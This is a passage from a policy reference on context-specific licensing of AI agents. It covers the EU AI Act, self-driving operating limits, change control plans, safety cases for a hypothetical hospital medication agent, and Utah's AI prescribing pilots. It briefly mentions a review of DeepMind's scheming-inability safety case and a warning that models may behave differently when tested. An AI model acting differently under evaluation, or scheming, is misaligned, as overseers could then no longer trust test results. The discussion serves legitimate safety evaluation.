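The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the concept of intended purpose to AI in general. Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider is roughly what this reference calls a developer. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system counts as "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and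 triaging emergency patients.

Unlike US drug law, the EU AI Act also restricts the institution that uses the product. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a hospital used a general office agent to triage emergency patients, the hospital would have to document and assess the agent as if it had built it. The original provider would have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This exception gives providers a reason to write broad exclusions into their terms.

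The Act has no separate category for agents. Article 25 covers general-purpose systems, so a general-purpose agent can become high-risk when a deployer uses it for a listed purpose. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety laws start on August 2, 2028. From December 2027, providers of Annex III systems will need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, provision for human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Deployers will have to monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Most providers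 of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, so Carpenter and Ezell cite the Act as an example of controlling market entry without full approval regulation.

This scheme has a gap for general coding agents. Suppose a bank's engineers use one to change payment rules, such as the rule that holds large transfers to new payees until someone checks them for fraud. Thieves can empty accounts if the agent sets the threshold too high, and thousands of rent payments get stuck if it sets it too low. The developer's declared purpose is writing software, and changing payment rules is not on the Annex III list, so the Act would probably not treat this use as high-risk. Banking law would still hold the bank responsible for its systems.

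For a bank's coding agent, the task to license is changing the rules that decide which payments go through, rather than "writing software" in general. Permissions are the practical way to mark the limits of that task. The agent might propose changes in a test copy of the payment system, with two engineers approving each one, and hold no credentials for the live system. The same agent could edit the bank's recruitment page without a licence. A list of approved tools would not be enough, because a coding agent that lacks a tool can often write one. The bank has to control which of its systems will accept the agent's commands.

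### Operating conditions for driverless vehicles

Permits for driverless vehicles go further than either kind of intended purpose, because they set limits that the vehicle itself must stay within. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which includes the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the company designed the system to drive itself.

California requires a manufacturer that wants to deploy self-driving vehicles to state the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that it has designed them to be incapable of doing so outside those conditions. In June 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for a system that drives while a person sits ready to take over. The permit covered certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles an hour. It excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain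 or fog.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise self-driving features for particular locations and circumstances. It also provides for separate permits, limited to stated areas, for passenger services such as robotaxis. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 and to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, as Interface explains, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode, and responsibility passes to the company behind it.

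Software could enforce several conditions of an agent's licence. A hospital's system could shut the agent down whenever no pharmacist is logged in, much as a car can be built not to drive itself above 40 miles an hour. This is a far stronger control than the signature the fentanyl programme relied on. Delegates at the MHRA workshop wanted makers to build in such limits, for example by confining a product's answers to predefined uses. One drawback they saw was that patients who are repeatedly refused answers may turn to a general chatbot without such limits.

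The comparison with cars fails when a limit depends on what the agent's words mean. A car can measure its speed and position, but no sensor can tell whether an agent is listing a discrepancy or recommending a dose. If the hospital agent writes "the pharmacist may want to review the warfarin", it could be doing either. Operating conditions therefore work much better for defining the institution, permissions and staffing in a licence than for defining the task.

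### When a changed agent becomes a new product

A licence also has to specify what it covers. As with drugs, the law could help define the unit, so legislators would have some choice. The model alone is too small a unit, because safeguards outside it can change the agent's output. TORTUS's rate of suspect notes fell by about half when its maker switched on safeguards outside the main model. A single hospital's installation is too large, because every hospital would need its own application and nobody could pool the evidence. The best compromise is probably the configured agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, in a given kind of institution.

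The size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether it makes a new product. The MHRA found that the type of change is not enough to decide this either. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for triaging skin lesions, explored letting clinicians confirm fewer of its results. Even if the model stayed the same, errors that a clinician now catches could reach patients. Panakeia, which makes software for analysing slides of bowel tumours, refined its data and optimised its model but concluded that neither the purpose nor the risk class had changed.

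For an agent, the three commonest changes call for different treatment:

- **Fine-tuning** is further training on selected examples, such as a hospital's own records. It can alter behaviour in cases that nobody meant to touch, so the agent needs retesting even if its task stays the same. Fine-tuning for a new task calls for a new licence.
- **New tools** matter according to the permissions they bring. A better drug dictionary is a minor change to the specimen agent. The ability to place orders would make it a different product.
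- **A model update** may be small or drastic. The team behind Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that drafts discharge summaries, found that it could count as major or minor depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and reasoned in a different way.

Updates can also come from the firm that supplies the model. Companies in the Airlock said that when they build on another firm's model, its behaviour may shift in ways that are hard to trace to a particular event. A licence holder would need a contract that lets it keep the tested version until it has checked the next one. Because small changes add up, the holder should compare each version with the one the regulator approved as well as with the previous one.

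Some updates to an agent should count as new products, but not all. An agent that changed monthly would never build up a long enough record to reveal rare harms if every update created a new product. But if no update did, a new model would be credited with the safety record of the one it replaced.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Device regulators mainly handle this problem through predetermined change control plans. The applicant sets out the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and how to reverse any that go wrong. The regulator, or an outside body it has approved, assesses the plan along with the product. The applicant can then make changes within the plan without a full reassessment. US law has allowed such plans for medical devices since December 2022, and the EU AI Act similarly exempts from reassessment certain changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

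Safe Summarisation's plan covers changes to its instructions, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. Each kind of change has its own triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off. The team tracks measures such as how many summary sentences the patient's notes support, and the plan blocks any update that misses a threshold on those measures. The developers also advise changing only one type of instruction at a time, so they can tell what caused any difference.

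The trial of this plan was incomplete. In MHRA's collection of case studies, the team cites the CREOLA paper, which found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes. Of those fabrications, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, and errors clustered in the sections on assessment and plan. The team concluded that updates should be scored separately on those sections. But its first baseline scored each summary as a whole and did not test for severity or bias. Scores also varied considerably between runs. An update could therefore pass on its average score while making more of the serious errors.

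British law has been slower to adopt these plans. MHRA published draft regulations on May 8, 2026 (NSF, *MHRA Reform 2026*, 2026) that would let software makers set out future changes in a plan (Latham & Watkins, *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*). These provisions would apply only to products that an outside approved body oversees, which excludes Class I devices such as TORTUS. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice to the government in September 2026. HTN reports that the commission wants MHRA to provide clear ways to authorise changes in advance, and thinks that some self-declared Class I products may need more oversight before deployment.

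For the example agent, a change plan could let the developer update the drug dictionary, reword instructions and move to a newer release in the same model family. Each new version would first have to do at least as well as the approved one on the same set of past admissions, with serious errors counted separately. It would then run silently alongside the old version for a few weeks before any pharmacist relied on it. Removing the pharmacist's check, extending the agent's use to children or letting it place orders would require a new application, even if the model had not changed.

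## Safety cases as evidence for one setting

A licence sets out what an agent may do, but the regulator also needs reasons to believe the agent will do it safely enough. The applicant would supply those reasons in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that requires a safety case to justify a system's safety "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". A safety case, like a drug company's dossier, therefore has to start from a named use.

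Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. Regulators in these industries tend to set a goal and let the operator choose and justify how to meet it, whereas drug regulators prescribe much more of the testing. The looser approach suits a technology that has no standard trial yet, but it gives applicants more room to choose favourable evidence.

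### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure of a safety case as claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot change a prescription". Evidence consists of test results, data and other facts that a reviewer can check. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, which test results alone do not show. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the case must state its scope, meaning the exact system, where it will run, the assumptions behind the case and how long the case remains valid. Reviewers should presume that the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

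A safety case usually splits a large claim into smaller ones that can be supported separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The example also lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undo a claim if true. Managers are deciding whether to fund further work, so the argument is only that RobotCorp could justify deployment once it had built certain controls and gathered the evidence.

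The draft safety case below is for the hospital agent that compares medication lists on admission. Like the specimen licence, it is invented. It assumes a trial of 3,000 admissions in which a ward pharmacist worked from the agent's draft lists. A second pharmacist then rebuilt every list from the original records without seeing the agent's draft. A "serious error" is a mistake in the agent's draft that the ward pharmacist missed and that could have killed the patient or caused lasting harm.

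The case covers only the licensed version, in hospitals that meet the licence's staffing conditions, for 12 months. It assumes that about one admission in 20 is complex, because the patient has failing kidneys, for example, or takes more than ten medicines. Its top claim is that serious errors will occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 admissions. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | Possible defeaters |
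|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists using the agent let through serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 admissions | No serious error in the 3,000 trial admissions | The trial used the licensed version, staffing and record systems | The next hospital has different patients, or the second pharmacist also missed errors |
| The agent cannot order, change or stop a medicine | Access settings, and failed attempts by outside testers to make it place an order | The hospital's own system refuses the action, whatever the agent attempts | An administrator gives the agent's account more permissions |
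| The agent handles known rare dangers correctly | Results on 400 constructed records, including conflicting allergy entries | The records contain dangers that are too rare for the trial to cover | A danger that nobody listed |
| The hospital will notice a decline | A monthly recheck of 100 random admissions, plus data on review times and corrections | In a rehearsal, staff doing the recheck found mistakes that the applicant had planted | Staff rush the recheck, or it includes too few complex cases |

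Buhl and colleagues say that regulators would typically set thresholds like the 1 in 1,000 used here. Regulators could also set a comparative standard, like the one developers of driverless cars often use when they argue that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. That might be a fairer test of the hospital agent, since pharmacists make mistakes without it too. The trial would then need a second group of patients whose pharmacists worked without the agent.

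### What 3,000 clean cases can show

A clean record does not prove that the error rate is zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

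With no serious errors in 3,000 cases, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a trial of this size would show at least one serious error more than 95% of the time. The invented trial only just supports the claim of fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 cases.

The bound holds for the mix of patients in the trial. Only 150 of the 3,000 admissions were complex, and for those patients alone the bound is 3/150, or 2%. The other 2,850 give a bound of about 0.105%. Now suppose that a specialist hospital, where 40% of admissions are complex, wants to use the same agent:

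0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 0.105% ≈ 0.86%

The same clean record is compatible with an error rate more than eight times higher. If the specialist hospital admits 20,000 adults a year, the evidence cannot rule out about 170 serious errors a year, compared with 20 for the trial's mix of patients. The true number might be zero in both cases. The confidence is also lower, at least 90% rather than 95%, because the result depends on two bounds that each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Restoring 95% confidence would raise the upper bound on the hospital's error rate to about 1.06%.

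More testing would lower the bound for complex patients only if it included more of them. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 complex cases without a failure, and a hospital where one admission in 20 is complex would need 60,000 admissions to supply them. An applicant who wants a licence for specialist hospitals would do better to run the next trial in one.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. It treats the cases as independent, but if the agent's drug dictionary has the wrong entry for one blood thinner, every patient on that drug faces the same error, and a trial with no such patients would miss it. The bound assumes that the second pharmacist found every serious error. If she found only half, it doubles to 0.2%. It also assumes that complex patients in the specialist hospital resemble those in the trial, but they may be transplant recipients whose medicines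 the agent has never had to compare, and reweighting corrects only for measured differences.

### Results at new sites and on new tasks

Recent studies of medical AI show that these differences are often large. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OrthoPilot, an agent that retrieves patient records and medical literature to advise on bone and joint conditions. On patients from Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, its diagnoses were right 81.95% of the time. At 60 other Chinese hospitals, the average was 72.77%, and individual hospitals ranged from 45.97% to 94.05%. Its treatment-planning score fell less, from 85.13% to 79.45%.

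The two tests used different cases, so the move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop. OrthoPilot beat three rival models on diagnosis in at least 57 of the 60 hospitals. That result would help a hospital choose between products, but a regulator has to decide whether the product is good enough for that hospital, where even the best available agent may be wrong half the time.

A tool can behave differently from one hospital to the next even when each hospital has adapted it to its own patients. The software company Epic sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model's second version on its own records. To catch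 60% of septic patients, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare could set its threshold at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold might miss many more cases than it expected.

At those thresholds, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The new version was better than the old one at all four sites, but Wong and colleagues still advise hospitals to validate it locally. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives similar advice about Epic's tools in general. It found that they performed worse and less consistently in independent studies than in the company's own figures.

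Some systems transfer well to new settings. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tested AI agents that build medical prediction models by themselves. Their models for one task kept nearly all of their score on intensive-care records from new hospitals, but their sepsis models kept only 41–63% at a new hospital. The agents rarely looked for such weaknesses, and checked performance by age or sex in just six of 168 valid experiments.

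Results in radiology are similarly mixed. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered. In one, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. In another, where the new patients were older people with injuries, specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70%. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested software that sorts patients' online enquiries. When the enquiries came from a national website instead of one hospital's app, a purpose-built classifier lost 9.8 points and two small language models lost about 20.

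An AI agent's performance can change more with a new task than with a new hospital. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on operating a simulated hospital records system with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra completed every sampled task in a set that includes finding a patient's latest magnesium result, but only 10% of the sampled physician workflows. In one of these workflows, the agent had to check a patient's kidney function, choose an antibiotic for a resistant infection and document that it was safe before chemotherapy. The physician sample had only about ten tasks, but models that attempted the full sets showed the same gap, with best scores of 87% on the first set and 3% on the physician workflows.

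An agent's performance also depends on the tools it is given. Qiao and colleagues gave another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the same tasks in two forms. On tasks from outside sources, it averaged 69.3 when it could query the records directly and 43.5 when it had to work through the screens. On the simpler set of record tasks, however, it scored 53.3% with direct queries and 80% with the screens. Testing the agent through one interface would not have shown how well it performed through the other, or even whether it did better or worse.

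The setting also includes the people who use the agent. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. This result is a good reason to test an agent together with the people who will use it, as the draft safety case does, although the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old and a hospital pharmacist knows far more than the average participant.

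Not every hospital needs its own trial of 3,000 patients. A hospital that resembles the trial sites might need only a few weeks of checking. But each new hospital needs some checking, because nobody can tell from the original test scores whether moving the agent there will be harmless.

### How little outcome evidence medical AI has

Regulators have not usually required this kind of evidence for medical AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched public records for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had trials that assessed outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission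 to hospital.

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The earlier product may have had little clinical testing. Nine of the 34 trials that did exist enrolled fewer than 100 people. Under the rule of three, even a trial of 100 patients with no failures only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%.

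The count is probably somewhat low, since manufacturers may have private studies and the researchers did not systematically look for unregistered trials. They also did not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI, which may be no better tested, and they class four of the 34 trials as retrospective in their table. When a device has no trial, a hospital has little public evidence to judge it by, though the device is not necessarily harmful. The missing trials also support Carpenter and Ezell's view that firms test more when approval depends on the results.

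Abulibdeh and colleagues want prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later trials of at least 2,000 that measure patients' outcomes. If no serious error occurred, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be 0.6% with 500 patients and 0.15% with 2,000.

Trials of this size can take less than a year. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in about 12 weeks. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the rest. After statistical adjustment, the result slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. An independent review found no sign of harm. This evidence is useful for similar Kenyan clinics but much weaker for an intensive care unit.

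Researchers also have to measure the outcome that the safety case makes a claim about. OrthoPilot went through a randomised trial with 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital, and the number of patients treated per bed rose from 11.90 to 13.06 over eight months. But the trial's main measures were efficiency, staff workload and patients' experience. A safety case could not use faster discharge as evidence of fewer medical errors without further argument.

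### What a safety case adds to a trial

Researchers running a trial count the failures that occur under its conditions. Some safety claims don't depend on such counts, because they follow from how the hospital has built the system. If the agent's account has no permission to order medicines, a reviewer can confirm this in an afternoon, and the finding holds equally for simple and complex cases. It also holds at any other hospital that sets up the account in the same way.

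A safety case can also address dangers too rare for a trial to measure well. Many people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. A trial of 3,000 admissions might include 20 such patients, and even if the agent made no errors with them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 14%. The applicant could instead construct several hundred records in which the weekly dose appears in confusing ways, and see whether the agent flags them. This would show whether the agent can handle the problem, though not how often it arises in practice. The applicant could also add a simple software rule that alerts the pharmacist to any daily methotrexate order, regardless of what the agent writes.

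Average scores can hide this kind of danger. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, language models that extracted symptoms from clinical notes performed well overall on a new group of patients. But one model, Llama-3.3-70B, found every mention of suicidal thoughts in one set of notes and only 80% in another. A hazard analysis would have identified that symptom beforehand as one that needed a separate result.

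Habli and colleagues want such analysis to connect clinical dangers with technical choices. In their example, clinicians worry that software recommending sepsis treatment might suggest a drug to raise blood pressure when the patient's is already high, so developers penalise that recommendation in training. The safety case records the link, and a later reviewer can ask whether the penalty worked.

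Combined safeguards can be less effective than they look. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 1 admission in 100, and pharmacists miss 1 mistake in 10. A serious mistake would then get past both in 1 admission in 1,000, provided pharmacists catch the agent's mistakes as often as they catch others. But omissions can be harder to catch, because a missing medicine leaves nothing on the page to arouse suspicion. If pharmacists missed half of the agent's omissions, and most of its mistakes were omissions, the figure would be closer to 1 in 200. The draft case avoids this problem by testing the agent and the pharmacist together.

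All of this is easier for a narrow use, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose systems may need to write safety cases for specific applications. They would still like broader cases to become possible, since developers and the public both benefit when a safe system can do more. A case for one hospital task also leaves out dangers that do not depend on the hospital, such as theft of the model.

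### Biased authors and missing assumptions

The company that wants the licence usually writes the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that the company's confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the argument. The paper's six reviewers examined a case that Google DeepMind had published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They could not tell which employees would use the model, how long the case would stay valid, or whether it covered the model alone or also its tools and guardrails.

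The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the case's assumptions, one of which was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. They pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that released faulty code in 2012, sent more than four million unintended orders within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A bank that wanted to license a coding agent for payment rules would have to explain why the same thing could not happen there.

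DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing the case, since the review would have been impossible otherwise. It may also have meant the document as research rather than as grounds for a decision. The review took about four person-months. If a regulator spent as long on each of 200 applications a year, it would need roughly 67 full-time reviewers. Standard templates and a confidential file on the underlying model that many applicants could rely on, like a drug master file, would reduce the work. But a mistaken assumption in a shared file could spread to every case that used it.

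Safety cases can also become a bureaucratic exercise. Habli and colleagues cite a warning about this from the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. They acknowledge that there is little solid evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory method, and that industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible. Buhl and colleagues note that judging a case is more subjective than checking compliance with a rule, so a weak case may sometimes pass. They also warn that AI models may behave differently when tested, which would make good results less reassuring.

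For these reasons, a regulator should probably specify some of the required evidence itself. It could require a trial with a minimum number of complex patients, define what counts as a serious error, and have someone other than the applicant choose part of the test set. The applicant would then have discretion mainly over the safeguards, the area it knows best.

### Keeping the case up to date

A sound safety case can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent. *Validation is not enough* found that clinical AI systems deteriorated after deployment, and proposed treating validation as evidence that holds for a limited time and under certain conditions. The agent can also change, for instance when a supplier updates the underlying model.

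Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers keep tracking the figures the case relies on, and decide in advance which events will require a revision. Lee and colleagues describe a more automated version, the "dynamic safety case", in which software connects claims to live measurements. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is no longer supported and somebody has to review the case.

For the hospital agent, one such measurement would be the share of complex patients, which the draft assumes is 5%. If a hospital opened a kidney unit and the share rose to 20%, the bound on serious errors would rise to about 0.48%, even if the agent and the pharmacists had not changed. The hospital could detect the increase in complex patients from its electronic records before anyone was hurt.

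New evidence can also strengthen a case. If the hospital rechecked another 1,350 complex admissions and found no serious errors, it would have 1,500 in total, and the bound for those patients would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The draft's monthly recheck of 100 random admissions would include only about five complex ones, so collecting 1,350 would take more than 22 years. The hospital should therefore deliberately recheck more of its complex admissions. It could combine the old and new results only while the agent remained essentially the same.

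*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* extends the idea to individual patients. An agent that manages someone's care for months may stop being suitable as the illness changes, even if its software stays the same. The paper proposes a "trajectory safety case" that states what the agent may do for the patient, who supervises it, and when its authority must shrink or end. An agent that adjusted insulin doses, for instance, might have to hand the decision back to a doctor if the patient's kidneys began to fail.

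*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes monitoring after deployment a condition of compliance for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed these duties, among others. But monitoring does not by itself update a safety case, since a provider could collect data diligently without checking whether the original argument still holds.

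A context-specific licence could close that gap by making permission depend on each claim. If the hospital stopped its monthly rechecks, it would no longer have evidence that it could notice a decline. The agent should then stop work until the checks resumed, even if no patient had been harmed.

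## Approval in stages: prescribing pilots and provisional licences

Regulators call an approval "conditional" in several senses. It may be limited in scope, as Revatio's is to high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It may depend on later evidence, so that a company can sell a drug on early results if it promises to finish a fuller trial. It may also require safeguards, such as the two hours of monitoring after a dose of Spravato. One licence can contain all three kinds of condition, as Utah's agreements for AI prescribing do. A clinic that skips a safeguard may put a patient in danger the same day, but when a company is late with a promised trial, there is no visible effect and the drug stays on sale.

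### Drugs approved on a promise

The FDA has offered "accelerated approval" since 1992, when many people with AIDS were dying before trials could finish. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness if trials show an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit does not appear.

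Makena, a hormone injection, shows how long that can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 to prevent premature birth, on evidence that women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found that it neither reduced early births nor improved babies' health. FDA officials proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal. The approval ended in April 2023, more than three years after the trial was published.

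Promised studies often run late. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 26 fulfilled commitments out of 85, which covers follow-up studies of every kind. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had missed their original completion date.

Drugs can also receive regular approval after a confirmatory trial that did not show longer survival or better quality of life. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed one of these benefits for 20 of them, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval.

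A company that already sells a drug gains little from a trial that might end its sales, and patients have less reason to join one if their doctor can prescribe the drug. A US law of December 2022 tries to fix both problems. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. Companies must report progress every 180 days, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The EU's version, called conditional marketing authorisation, must be renewed every year, so a company that falls behind has to explain the delay each time it applies.

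Evidence after initial approval should be cheaper to collect for an agent than for a drug, because the software can log every case. But someone, in medicine usually a doctor, still has to judge whether each decision was right.

### How Utah lets software prescribe

Utah has the nearest thing to an existing licence for an AI agent. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the office's first agreement for AI prescribing, and it lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Despite the word "draft" in the title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. A second company, Nolla Health, began issuing first prescriptions for acne on October 5, 2026.

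By their terms, neither agreement is an approval. The state promises not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed and unprofessional practice as long as the company complies with the agreement. This makes the limits on scope strong, at least on paper. If Doctronic used its software to renew a prescription for an unlisted drug, the promise would not cover that renewal, and the state could act against the company under ordinary licensing law.

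The main terms are below. Those for Nolla come partly from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

| Term | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Issue first prescriptions and refills for mild to moderate acne |
| Drugs | About 190 common medicines | Topical treatments only |
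| Exclusions | Controlled substances, injectables, new prescriptions, changes to treatment | Patients under 18, oral drugs, severe acne |
| Doctor reviews each case before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | About the next 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |
| Escalation to a clinician | Complex cases, conflicting records, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Poor progress at weekly check-ins, or a need for a drug that isn't topical |
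| Reports to the state | Monthly, and a final report within 30 days of the end | Monthly |
| Length | 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to 12 months | 12 months from launch |

A Doctronic renewal begins with a check of the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription records, and sends the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy with a notice that an AI system produced it.

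The drug list, which the agreement calls a formulary, ranges from vitamin D to blood thinners. It includes both sildenafil (Viagra) and nitroglycerin, a nitrate. Viagra's label says it must not be taken with nitrates. Each drug is suitable for renewal on its own, so the list can't prevent the dangerous combination. The interaction check has to detect it, and can do so only if Surescripts or the patient reports the other drug.

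The formulary also pairs each drug with one or two diagnoses. But the clause that limits Doctronic to the list mentions only medicines, so it is unclear whether the company may renew a listed drug that a doctor prescribed off-label. The software has to ask about the diagnosis, which most US pharmacies don't know.

Nolla's software has less freedom than Doctronic's. It works from photographs of the face and structured health information, and the company says it can only choose among preapproved treatment pathways. That makes the pilot easier to test, even though starting a treatment is a bigger step than continuing one.

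### What the first 100 or 250 patients can show

Neither company has to treat many patients before doctors stop checking prescriptions in advance. By the rule of three, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% after 100 cases without one, 1.2% after 250, and 0.6% after 500. If Doctronic made no serious errors with the 250 patients in its first stage and then served 10,000 people, there could still be up to 120 serious errors among them. If it also made none in the second stage, for a total of 1,250 patients, that upper limit would fall to 24.

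Whether these numbers are good enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, while an unsuitable acne cream will usually cause irritation or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it. A drug regulator would demand far more evidence for the blood thinner, but Utah's agreement puts blood thinners and vitamins through the same stages.

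The first 250 patients are also spread over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. If ten of them took a blood thinner and had no problems, the upper bound on the rate of problems with blood thinners would be about 26%. An error specific to one drug could easily stay hidden, though a common error in how the software takes a medical history would probably show up because it would affect patients on many drugs.

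The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no numerical pass mark for any of these rates. It also doesn't tie the stages to a version of the software, and Doctronic plans to update the system regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it further. The system that enters the third stage could therefore differ considerably from the one doctors checked in the first.

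Sampling becomes the main check in that third stage, and it can miss a sudden deterioration. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes ten of them seriously wrong. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Weighting the sample towards riskier drugs would improve those chances without taking more of doctors' time.

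### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions each time. It warned that a patient who keeps refilling without assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years.

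The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also pointed out that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

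The state's main reason for continuing the pilot is sound, but only for the first stage. While a doctor checks every renewal beforehand, suspending the pilot would prevent little harm and would stop the collection of evidence. The board's objection is mostly about the second stage, when this reason no longer applies. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension in May. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

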